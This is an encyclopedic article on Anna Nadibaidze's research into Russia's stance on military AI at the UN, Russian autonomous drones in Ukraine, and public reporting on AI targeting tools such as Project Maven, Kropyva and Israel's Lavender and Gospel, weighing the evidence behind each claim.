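# Anna Nadibaidze on Russian military AI and AI-based decision support in warfare

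## Anna Nadibaidze's career and the debate on AI in warfare

Anna Nadibaidze is a political scientist who studies military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies in Odense. Nadibaidze has written about what Russian leaders and diplomats say about AI and autonomous weapons, and about how armed forces use AI software when deciding what or whom to attack. Much of this work is co-authored, most often with Ingvild Bode, the professor of international politics who directs the center and has led the three research projects Nadibaidze took part in there.

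Nadibaidze has a BA in political science and history from McGill University (2015), an MSc in international relations from the London School of Economics (2016) and a PhD in political science from the University of Southern Denmark (2024), according to the profile *Anna Nadibaidze* from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, Canada. She was a Balsillie Scholar there from September to November 2026. Her doctoral project ran from March 2021 to February 2024, according to the Center for War Studies' staff page *Anna Nadibaidze*. It used Russia as a case to examine why states pursue AI, and took a constructivist approach, which explains states' conduct partly by their ideas of who they are. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's contributor page *Ms Anna Nadibaidze* described the subject as the relationship between AI development and Russian state identity.

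The doctorate was part of a larger project, AutoNorms, and Nadibaidze dates the start of this work to joining it in March 2021. Nadibaidze told Branka Marijan in their interview *Q&A* (2025) that a United Nations report stated just then that fully autonomous weapons had been used for the first time in an armed conflict, the civil war in Libya. Nadibaidze's current post, from August 2025 to July 2028, is on a successor project, HuMach.

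### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

Targeting is the process by which armed forces select and strike people or objects. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) describe it as a cycle with many steps, including identifying, tracking, vetting and approving a target, each of which involves processing a lot of information. AI can be used at any step, but most public debate has been about the last one, the strike itself.

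An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. UN documents use the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). An AI decision support system (AI DSS) is software rather than a weapon. It analyses large amounts of data, finds patterns, predicts what may happen or recommends a course of action to the people who make the decision.

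Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy artillery in a valley. It could send a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area looking for a target. An operator enters the area and the type of target, then launches the drone. Later, the software matches a shape in the camera image to that type, and the drone dives without anyone having looked at that particular vehicle. Loitering munitions are autonomous weapons only when used this way; many leave the final choice to an operator. The army could instead use a program that sorts through drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls and lists a dozen places where guns probably stand, but cannot fire at them. An officer reads the list, strikes out some entries and approves one, and a gun crew fires.

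The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons defines them in much the same way. Its provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. This includes the drone over the valley, although its operator chose what kind of target it should look for, but not the listing program, because a person decides whether to fire after the program produces its list.

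How much that person adds depends on whether he or she has the time and the original images to check the list. An officer with a few seconds and a long queue can do little more than agree. Bode, Nadibaidze and their three colleagues argue in the AutoNorms project's *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* (2025) that reducing the human role to ticking a box is comparable in effect to letting the software act autonomously. This is the main reason they give decision support as much attention as weapons.

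Decision support is much older than AI. Armies have long used programs with fixed rules, for instance to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang focus instead on software that learns statistical patterns from data, where the path from input to output is often hard to follow. They also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software helps its users, and they keep the term only because it is widely used.

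International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs both kinds of system. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. Under the GGE's draft, these duties bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not … machines". The officer who approves an entry on the list is therefore still accountable for it, even if nobody can reconstruct why the software put it there.

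### The UN talks and the consensus rule

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty from the early 1980s to which states have added five protocols on particular weapons. The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017, as Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The group is open to all states in the convention and can make recommendations to them, but it cannot make law.

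Both bodies decide by consensus, so a text passes without a vote if no state objects. The mandate recorded by the United Nations (2022) requires the expert group to work and adopt its report this way, and the convention's 128 parties then follow the same rule when they meet. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore block it by refusing the agenda, the expert group's report, the mandate to negotiate or the final text. It seldom has to, because the other states need its consent and tend to weaken the wording until it agrees.

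The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. The expert group had adopted its final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account. He writes that "instrument" replaced "protocol" during the last night, and that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone from the text on the screen by half past three in the morning. Russia would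 not accept "negotiate", so the states settled on "elaborate".

A promise to work on an instrument by 2028 remained, but whether the instrument would be legally binding was left open. Løvold has a side in the dispute, but the news agencies' accounts agree with his on the outcome and Russia's part in it. The Associated Press noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that any single country can block an agreement.

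These talks have included little discussion of decision support. The expert group's mandate concerns weapons, so its members discuss what the AutoNorms team calls the tail end of targeting. The UN General Assembly did not ask for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons until December 2024, and the AutoNorms team wrote its submission in reply.

### AutoNorms and the projects that followed

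AutoNorms started from the idea that if a treaty takes decades or never comes, it matters what armed forces get used to in the meantime. The European Research Council funded the project with about 1.5 million euros, and it ran from August 2020 to July 2025. In the project, a norm means a standard of what counts as appropriate. Scholars of international relations had mostly looked for norms in public debate and written law. In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, the project's opening outline, Bode proposed studying practices instead, meaning the patterned ways in which people develop, test and use weapons. The question was whether these practices establish what is acceptable before diplomats discuss it. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), a profile of the project, gives the example of landmines, which armies used for decades before states wrote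 a convention about them.

Bode's outline names four settings in which to look:

- The military setting, where a wish for speed and efficiency pulls against older ideas of courage and honour. American doctrine called for more autonomy, for example, while the US armed forces cancelled several programmes out of reluctance to hand the decision to kill to machines.
- The transnational political setting, which means the UN talks, including the campaigners and officials who take part in them.
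- The dual-use setting, where civilian technology such as self-driving cars may or may not carry over to the battlefield, and where Google employees protested against their company's work for the Pentagon.
- The popular imagination, in which films and novels about robots shape what people find natural or frightening.

The team studied these settings in China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Bode chose these countries because they had invested the most in military AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries, which made them most likely to set the standard for others. The team later added France and India.

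The central finding concerns human control, the disputed requirement that people keep meaningful influence over the use of force. *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, states that a norm requiring very little of the human has already emerged from practice. People have a reduced role in specific decisions to use force, and those involved regard this as normal. In air defence, the clearest case, a supervisor sees that the system has marked an object as a target and must answer yes or no. Bode told Ruigrok that the supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds to do so.

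The claim that operators often have a small role is fairly well supported. Air defence systems have been in service for decades, and their failures, including cases where crews shot down their own side's aircraft, led to reports that describe how people worked with them. It is harder to show that this small role has become a norm. A habit becomes a norm only if states think it appropriate, and they keep most of what they think about such systems secret. The team therefore relies on how governments reacted once the UN debate began. Some ignored the older systems, some argued that these fall outside the debate because they have human operators, and some held them up as best practice. The last group plainly approved of the arrangement. Silence is weaker evidence, since a defence ministry may have other reasons for it. In her outline, Bode also presents the idea that practices shape norms as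 the project's argument from the start, and she names no result that would have counted against it. AutoNorms is better read as a well-documented way of seeing the problem than as a test of that idea.

Two projects have built on this work. AutoPractices, which ran from June 2024 to December 2025, worked with practitioners and experts to turn the findings into best practices for keeping people in charge of military AI, which it published as *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). HuMach, funded by the Independent Research Fund Denmark, studies "distributed agency", the sharing of a decision between people and machines so that neither alone produces the outcome. It began a year before Nadibaidze's own post on it, in August 2024, according to the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024).

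### From Russian statements to targeting software

The AutoNorms team could not watch Russian or Chinese military exercises. Bode told Ruigrok that they instead sat in on UN meetings, talked to diplomats and company representatives on condition of anonymity, read manufacturers' brochures, and compared military systems with similar civilian ones that have better public documentation. Nadibaidze's own publications draw on three kinds of material, which differ considerably in what they can establish.

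The studies of Russia, published mostly between 2022 and 2024, are based on official statements. Their best-known argument is that Russia's position on autonomous weapons reflects the country's view of itself as a great power. Speeches and diplomatic papers are good evidence of how a leadership wants to be seen, but not of what its army can do.

Work on decision support relies mainly on public reports about systems in use, written by journalists, researchers and the companies that sell the systems. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang present their 2024 review as an indication of trends, because it is difficult to establish without privileged access what part the software played in any particular strike. The third kind of work combines conceptual argument with consultation. For *Map of Practices* (2025), Nadibaidze and Bode drew on a survey and interviews within a project that involved 47 people, including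 lawyers, soldiers, engineers and campaigners. The organisers chose them for their expertise and published no breakdown by profession. Such a consultation can gather good ideas about what should be done, but it cannot show how common a view is or whether a practice works in combat.

In their 2025 interview, Marijan asked which changes had stood out since Nadibaidze began this work. Nadibaidze first said that the debate had widened beyond autonomous weapons, and that many researchers, Nadibaidze included, had become more interested in how people mean to work with AI, for instance through decision support in targeting, than in "killer robots" replacing them. Nadibaidze added that more information had come out, notably from Ukraine, and that the governance debate had shifted from arms control towards non-binding principles of "responsible AI".

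Nadibaidze changed subject gradually. An article on the Russian leadership's AI narrative and the review of decision support both came out in 2024. Nadibaidze also applied the method of the earlier articles on Moscow to new subjects. A 2025 article examines how American defence start-ups talk about algorithmic warfare, and a 2026 article with R. Vanderborght examines virtual demonstrations of AI decision support systems. The project at the Balsillie School in the autumn of 2026 was an attempt to develop a framework for assessing the risks of AI in targeting decisions.

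## Russian statements on military AI and the test of the war in Ukraine

Russian diplomats have argued at the UN against a treaty, a political declaration and even a voluntary code of conduct on autonomous weapons, even though Russia lags behind the United States and China in AI and limits would hold these rivals back. Nadibaidze tried to explain why in a 2022 article in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*.

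Earlier explanations started from Russia's interests. Moscow wants to catch up without restrictions, Russian arms manufacturers have products to protect, and the army must guard long borders with a shrinking number of soldiers. Nadibaidze accepts all this but traces these interests partly to great power identity, the leadership's view of Russia as one of the few leading states. This identity includes the ideas of multipolarity and equal status. Multipolarity is a world order with several centres of power, including Russia, instead of one dominant state. Equal status means that the other great powers treat Russia as their peer and settle no important question without it.

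### Great power identity in Russia's UN statements

Nadibaidze went through the online records of CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022, reading the papers Russia submitted and listening to recordings of its delegates. Nadibaidze interpreted each statement in light of what Russian leaders say elsewhere about their country's place in the world, rather than searching for words such as "sovereignty". The article sorts the statements by subject: rules for the weapons, human control, and technology in general.

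In a 2018 paper, Russia warned against a definition that would sort weapons into good and bad according to "the political preferences of a particular group of States". Nadibaidze interprets this as resistance to a world in which one state or a small group makes the rules. Russia had made much the same complaint in 2017 about the treaty against cluster munitions. It wants to keep the talks in the CCW, where decisions need its consent. Nadibaidze compares this privilege to Russia's veto in the UN Security Council and argues that both support Russia's image of itself as a great power.

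Russia agrees that people must keep control of weapons but holds that the methods should be "left to the discretion of States". In 2017 it accepted that "meaningful human control" might be a useful idea, but by 2019 its delegates called the idea purely subjective and warned that states could use it to pursue narrow national interests. Nadibaidze reads this as the stance of a great power that does not let others tell it how to run its army.

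Russia has dismissed much of the debate about the technology as speculative, arguing that fully autonomous weapons do not exist. But it has praised autonomous functions already in use, for instance against terrorists and mines. A 2021 paper warned against "hasty decisions that could hinder technological progress". Nadibaidze connects this to equal status, since Russia does not want other states to establish their view of technology in writing before it has expressed its own.

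### Other explanations

Nadibaidze argues that identity "guides" the Russian position, but states that the article does not argue for a linear causal link between identity and policy. This modest claim is hard to test because a government with no great power ambitions could have written the same papers if it wanted to avoid restrictions.

A country that is behind in military AI could have practical reasons to refuse limits on it, so the puzzle at the start of the article is also easier to explain than it seems. Other states could not easily check what software a drone runs, so the country might fear that it would obey a ban while its rivals cheated. It might also expect to catch up, or need machines to replace soldiers it does not have.

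Nadibaidze cites Russia's objections to rules on cluster munitions and mines as evidence that its worry about equal treatment extends beyond AI. The objections are equally good evidence that Moscow distrusts humanitarian arms control in general, which could also explain its position on military AI.

The United States, India and Israel also thought it too early for new rules, and delegates from France, Germany and India worried that the debate would harm technology's reputation. Nadibaidze answers that many of these governments still wanted the group to agree on something. France and Germany proposed a clear commitment to human control, and the United States and four allies proposed a guide to good practice. Russia saw no reason for any framework. Its rejection of any framework is better evidence for the identity argument than its opposition to new rules, since a non-binding guide would have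 constrained the Russian army little. A cautious negotiator might still refuse such a guide for fear that it would lead to a treaty.

The episode that best fits the argument came in March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation held up the expert group's session over procedure and complained that European Union restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position". The complaint concerned how others treated Russia rather than weapons, although delay also suited Moscow. The article compares other states only briefly. Finding out whether the language of equality and sovereignty is peculiar to Russia would require reading American or Israeli statements in the same way. The article establishes that Russian diplomats consistently used this language, but not that they would have acted differently if they had seen their country differently.

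Nadibaidze advises campaigners who want a ban within the CCW to shift their case somewhat away from humanitarian concerns, which Moscow regards as a pretext, and towards security and stability. They could talk about malfunctions, poor data, hacking, escalation in a crisis and the effects on nuclear deterrence. Because Moscow sees itself as a guarantor of global security, on a par with the other nuclear powers, it may find these arguments harder to dismiss. If Russia mainly wants to avoid restrictions, however, changing the argument will achieve little. Nadibaidze also considers a treaty made without Russia, which could still make the weapons harder to justify, as earlier bans did for other weapons.

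### Plans and debates before the invasion

*Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) examines what Russian officials, officers and military journals said at home, while UN papers show what Russia tells other governments. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, published the report in January 2022, a month before the invasion.

Russian military writers distinguish automation, which covers remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, from "intellectualization", which means building in machine learning. The report mentions the second term only in passing but makes a similar distinction, finding that Russia was fairly good at automation, which Soviet engineers had begun with remotely controlled tanks before the Second World War, and much weaker at machine learning. Two years later, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described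 "intellectualized" warfare as the Russian Defence Ministry's next step after digital systems, with AI sorting data and advising commanders.

Russia wanted such weapons partly for practical reasons. Guarding the border takes many people. Conditions in the Arctic are harsh, so the state shipbuilding corporation planned an underwater robot to protect the Arctic shelf and its drilling platforms. The army was short of personnel and had far less money than its American and Chinese counterparts. Status was also a reason. President Vladimir Putin called leadership in AI a question of "the place of Russia in the world", and in 2021 the Marker, a robotic ground vehicle, appeared on a postage stamp.

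State companies and institutes did most of the work. Rostec, the largest state corporation in the field, comprises hundreds of entities, including the arms maker Kalashnikov. In 2012 the government founded the Advanced Research Foundation as a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but the foundation's 2021 budget was only about 63 million dollars. Nadibaidze thought the leadership had only recently understood how much the army could gain from civilian firms, and noted that Russia relied heavily on foreign chips.

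In 2014 the Defence Ministry set a goal of making 30% of Russia's combat power robotic by 2025. The goal was loosely worded. It covered "robotized" forces as well as partly or fully autonomous ones, and one cannot count combat power. An army with enough remotely piloted drones could declare the goal met without using any AI. When the report came out, most of Russia's uncrewed vehicles were still in development, and those in service had human operators. The Uran-9, a robotic tank, had performed badly in Syria.

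The report ends with Russian debates about autonomous weapons. The foundation's deputy director said that robots should spare soldiers' lives but that people must always set their tasks. A Rostec director said that an operator must be completely certain of the target before switching a machine to full autonomy. Some recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack to be a false alarm. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, was much bolder. He announced in May 2021 that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight on their own, while its diplomats were telling the UN that such weapons did not exist.

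Nadibaidze concludes from this contradiction that Russians were still arguing about autonomy. The statements may also differ just because they were meant for different audiences, since Shoigu was praising Russian industry while the diplomats were resisting rules. The ministry's working definition adds to the confusion by describing an autonomous weapon as uncrewed equipment "that is not a munition" and that works autonomously, by remote control or both. This includes remotely controlled vehicles but, read literally, excludes loitering munitions, the weapons with which Russia later came closest to full autonomy.

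### The leadership's AI narrative

Nadibaidze returned to the gap between Russia's statements and its capabilities in a 2024 article on the leadership's AI narrative. Most of the material came from the websites of the president, the government and three news agencies, which Nadibaidze searched for "artificial intelligence" before selecting relevant speeches, interviews, photographs and videos by hand. In this narrative, the state is leading Russia towards a place among the top countries in AI despite many obstacles. Officials repeatedly claim that Russia can compete, is modernising and will achieve technological sovereignty, meaning independence from foreign technology.

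Nadibaidze argues that the Russian leadership keeps telling this story, even though it does not match the facts, because of ontological security, a term in international relations for a stable sense of who one is. The leadership cannot be sure that other states recognise Russia as a great power, and the story helps it hold on to that self-image. Speeches are weak evidence for this explanation because they cannot show what leaders need or believe, and ordinary propaganda for voters and investors would sound the same.

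Russia's planning documents are more modest than its speeches. The national AI strategy, which the government updated in February 2024, names the United States and China as the leading countries. According to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), the strategy concentrates on applying models that others have developed and does not present Russia as a competitor at the frontier of research. Officials therefore seem to know that the speeches are exaggerated, so the narrative looks more like an attempt to impress others than self-deception.

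The claim to sovereignty is less accurate. In November 2025 Putin insisted that the armed forces use only domestic AI. Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examined data on 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and found that more than half came from US-based companies. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, likewise traces supposedly Russian-made AI computers to smuggled Western chips.

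### Drones in Ukraine

The war let outsiders compare Russia's narrative with the weapons in use. In March 2023, Nadibaidze (2023) judged in *La guerre « low-tech » de la Russie contre l’Ukraine a discrédité son récit* that the invasion had discredited the narrative of a modern Russian army. RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network, published the English version.

Russian sources indicated only that the KUB, a loitering munition found in Kyiv in 2022, flew by itself to a target that a person had already chosen, though reporters had called it a possible killer robot. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones seemed to have no sensors or software to recognise targets. Rostec advertised another loitering munition, the Lancet, as "highly autonomous", but outsiders could not tell whether any Lancet had attacked in an autonomous mode. The makers of the POM-3 landmine said that it could distinguish soldiers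 from civilians, which experts thought very unlikely. Nadibaidze argued that such claims served to keep up Russia's image as a great power, mostly for its own citizens, and to make its attacks look precise and lawful.

Nadibaidze also expected the gap between Russia's words and its capabilities to widen as sanctions cut off technology and programmers left the country. For a while this looked right. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War published a report titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. An analyst interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said Russian operators still had to determine the target, though their drones were increasingly able to pursue it afterwards.

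The strongest evidence of a change is the V2U, a small drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, which an operator could have used to communicate with them. Drones from October and November had no modem or any other means of communication, but carried a small Nvidia computer and software trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Nobody can approve or call off an attack by a drone without a link, so if it picks a target from its camera images, it is an autonomous weapon. A drone without a link could instead fly to fixed coordinates, but it would then have little use for software that recognises vehicles. Bondar's conclusion that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon therefore seems well founded.

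One incident Bondar cites is less convincing. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a crowd of vehicles and civilians and then attacked. V2Us recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

Most Russian drones are less autonomous than the V2U. On the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, the operator locks on to a target and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming breaks the link. The software follows contrast and movement but does not identify the object. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. According to Bondar, even the Lancet still depends largely on its operator, with some help from software in the final approach.

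The Molniya is also a partial exception to state-led development. Volunteers built the first ones in garages, and the government paid for mass production only after the drone had proved effective at the front. Kronshtadt, a company that Nadibaidze had named in 2022 as successful in winning ministry contracts, did much worse. In 2021 it presented plans for an attack drone that would control a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that Russia ever used such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt.

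Reports from the end of 2026 suggest that autonomy has spread to long-range weapons:

- Newer versions of the Geran, as Russia calls its Shaheds, have cameras that read the ground below, according to Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*.
- Several types of strike weapon contain civilian Nvidia modules, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026).
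- Drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

Using a camera to navigate is different from choosing a target. American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by comparing the ground with stored images in the 1980s. A Ukrainian investigation from November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, makes this distinction. It treats as established that Russian drones and missiles can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets and continue after losing contact with the operator. For weapons that search for and choose targets themselves, it relies on Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine wreckage but also has an interest in stressing the danger.

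Nadibaidze's 2023 judgement was sound for the first year of the war, and the warning about manufacturers' claims has held up well, as Kronshtadt shows. The forecast of a widening gap has not held up, at least for drones, because sanctions failed to keep out the small commercial computers that simple autonomy requires, and the volunteers who built the Molniya did not need a large state programme.

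### Russia's position up to 2026

Nadibaidze's forecast about diplomacy was more accurate. In 2022 she thought Russia unlikely to change its position or to join talks outside the CCW. In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako finds Russia making the same arguments in a working paper of March 2024 and a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025: existing law is enough, each state decides how to exercise control, and moving the talks elsewhere would be "counterproductive". Russia still opposed binding rules at the review conference in November 2026.

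Russia has become more specific about control. It now lists measures that can keep people responsible, including limits on the type of target, the area and the time of an attack, testing, operator training, and the ability to intervene or switch a weapon off. Nobody can do either with a V2U that has no modem once it is out of reach. Russia treats the list as a set of options, so it could reply that the other measures suffice, but this leaves it a great deal of discretion.

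Russia also argues that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. The Lieber Institute article contrasts this claim with the toll from short-range drones in Ukraine, which killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than the year before. These figures are not a direct test of the claim, because people steer most such drones to the target. Some operators have deliberately hunted civilians with drones guided over fibre-optic cables, which gave them full control to the end. These attacks undermine Russia's assurance that human oversight and technical safeguards will keep attacks lawful, and show that human control alone does not protect civilians from an operator who means to kill them.

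Between 2022 and 2026 Russia went from using remotely piloted drones to using weapons that probably choose their own targets, while its basic position at the UN stayed the same. This counts against the idea that states favour rules when they are behind and oppose them when they are ahead. It doesn't show whether Russia is motivated by its identity as a great power or simply by a wish to act without restrictions, because either motive would have led it to refuse limits both when it had few such weapons and once it had some to protect.

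## Public reporting on AI targeting tools in US operations, Ukraine and Gaza

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang based their November 2024 review of decision support systems on public reports that had appeared by that September, which they could not independently verify. Their main cases are the American programme Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They chose these because other writers had discussed them widely and information was available. Choosing cases this way favours systems that a company advertises or a whistleblower exposes.

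The review distinguishes three types of AI decision support system by what the software is mainly for:

- Description and analysis: it collects and presents data, for instance as a map of enemy positions.
- Prediction and extrapolation: it uses patterns in past data to estimate what is likely, such as whether someone belongs to an armed group.
- Prescription: it recommends a course of action, such as which weapon to use against which target.

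One system can do several of these things. An officer looking at a map still has to judge what it means, but a score or recommendation already includes part of that judgement.

Nadibaidze and colleagues apply these types loosely in the table that summarises their cases. The only system they list under prediction is Skynet, an American programme that scored Pakistani phone users as possible couriers for terrorist groups. They put Israel's Lavender, which also scores people, under description and "identification of potential targets", and a Ukrainian program that assigns targets to guns under description alone. The accounts of individual systems in the text are a better guide to how much each one leaves its users to decide.

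### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. By 2019, American drones had recorded over four million hours of video in the Middle East. Google helped build the project's software until 2018, when its employees protested, and the data company Palantir later became the main contractor.

Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, infrared readings and location data. Image recognition software searches this data for objects it has learned to recognise from examples labelled by people. The results appear on a map, with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around places the military must not strike. An officer then decides what to do. In February 2024 US forces used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central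 Command, told Bloomberg that people had double-checked its recommendations.

The review's most useful figures come from another Bloomberg report, about the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Human analysts there could identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Maven, whose rate fell to 30% on cloudy or snowy days. These figures seem to measure how often people and software recognised tanks, not how often they mistook a lorry for a tank, which is the more dangerous error for civilians. Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that runs Maven's image recognition, claimed in 2024 that its models matched or exceeded human performance. Nadibaidze and colleagues report no test results supporting this claim, which may refer to newer models or easier conditions.

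A senior targeting officer told Bloomberg that Maven made it possible to approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of 120. The officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept". Forty-five seconds may be enough for a final signature on a target that several analysts have already examined, but not if the officer is the first person to look at it. The review does not include this information. It quotes another targeting official who would not fully trust Maven, even though doing so would be faster, because it "would introduce errors".

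Maven has since taken on more of the targeting process. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis, describes how a user can select a target the software has detected and compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can rank these options, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. In the review's terms, Maven is now prescriptive as well as descriptive. It also includes Claude, a large language model (software that processes and writes text) made by Anthropic. Such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can suggest courses of action.

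In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It provides evidence of the speed but no error rates, so the claim about quality remains unproven.

### Ukrainian and Russian software

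The most widely used Ukrainian system in the review is Kropyva, which a volunteer group called Army SOS developed in 2014. A scout types the coordinates of a Russian position into an app on a tablet. The app sends them to the nearest artillery battery and calculates how to aim. The crew then fires. Reportedly, 90 to 95% of Ukrainian gunners use it.

Griselda works at an earlier stage, collecting information from satellites, drones, social media, news reports and hacked Russian databases and extracting enemy positions from it. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wrote that users receive a piece of information 28 seconds after it enters the system. Delta, which the Defence Ministry created with NATO partners, combines such reports into live maps that commanders use to decide where to attack. Palantir's MetaConstellation similarly combines commercial satellite images, heat-sensor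 data and drone footage. The company's chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed that its software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Fedorov said only that the army used such systems to put together data about Russian troops.

Some of these tools may not use AI. GIS Arta, which matches targets with guns much as a taxi app matches passengers with drivers, may be what one expert called "traditional software". Kropyva's aiming calculations also resemble the fixed formulas that Nadibaidze and colleagues exclude from their subject. They acknowledge the uncertainty but keep both systems in their table of AI tools. Kropyva is good evidence that software has made Ukrainian artillery faster, but not that machine learning was responsible.

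The review also quotes a study by Vitaliy Goncharuk, who wrote that Ukrainian operators have only two to five seconds between identifying a target and engaging it, and warned that human approval could become a "formality". The review does not name the system, which matters because a drone pilot chasing a vehicle has much less time than a staff officer reading a list.

Even less is known about Russian systems. State-controlled media described Acacia-M as an automated system that sends commanders a live analysis of the battlefield, and reported in 2018 that the army would adopt it by the end of 2019. In 2023 the state corporation Rostec presented another version, Acacia-E, which it said could track up to 2,000 air targets and update the data every three to ten seconds. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish whether the army intended or was able to use it. The evidence is slightly better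 for Bylina, which detects enemy radars and radios and works out how to jam them. Reports of Russia using and losing it in Ukraine began to appear in October 2023, but the claim that it contains AI comes from state-controlled media.

According to the review, all such software suffers from a lack of suitable training data, because armies fight too rarely and each war is different. Ukraine has begun to supply such data. In November 2026, Denmark gained access to Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training AI on millions of images and other data from the battlefield, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). The Danish ministry did not specify which tasks the new models would perform. Models trained on images of Ukrainian fields and Russian tanks may still fail elsewhere, as Maven did in snow.

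### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Israel used AI to find targets in Gaza well before the present war. Its officers called the fighting of May 2021 "the first AI war", when the army was already using the Gospel system. In 2022 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said the army now identified as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days by its own count, or about 430 a day.

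The public record describes three main tools:

- Gospel processes intelligence data and recommends buildings and other structures to attack.
- Lavender processes surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. It gives people a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Islamic Jihad.
- Where's Daddy takes the names of people already on a target list, apparently follows their mobile phones, and signals when they have entered their homes.

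Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the tools similarly and includes a fourth, which tracked phones to monitor the evacuation of parts of northern Gaza. Most of the detail about how soldiers used the tools comes from +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, whose journalists interviewed Israeli whistleblowers. Many later publications repeat these interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

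Lavender's developers gave it data about known militants, and it looked for other people with similar characteristics. These include patterns of phone calls, social media contacts and frequent changes of address, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*. This method can flag innocent people who have the same habits. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of Skynet, which assigned a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His reporting on militants required him to travel and make calls like a courier.

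According to +972's sources, Israeli analysts before the war verified that a person was a senior militant, cross-checked his address and established when he was at home. During the first two weeks of the war, they did this only for samples of Lavender's list. They stopped when a sample proved 90% accurate, and after that the army treated the list as "an order". The remaining check reportedly took 20 seconds and was meant to confirm that the target was male, so it would not have caught a man marked by mistake.

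The review does not give the length of the list. A Guardian headline in April 2024 put it at 37,000, and The Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper, also reports that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men at one stage. If the sample was representative, 10% of them, or about 3,700, were listed wrongly. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The calculation also depends on what the analysts counted as correct. If they accepted a loose connection to Hamas, the number of non-fighters on the list would be higher.

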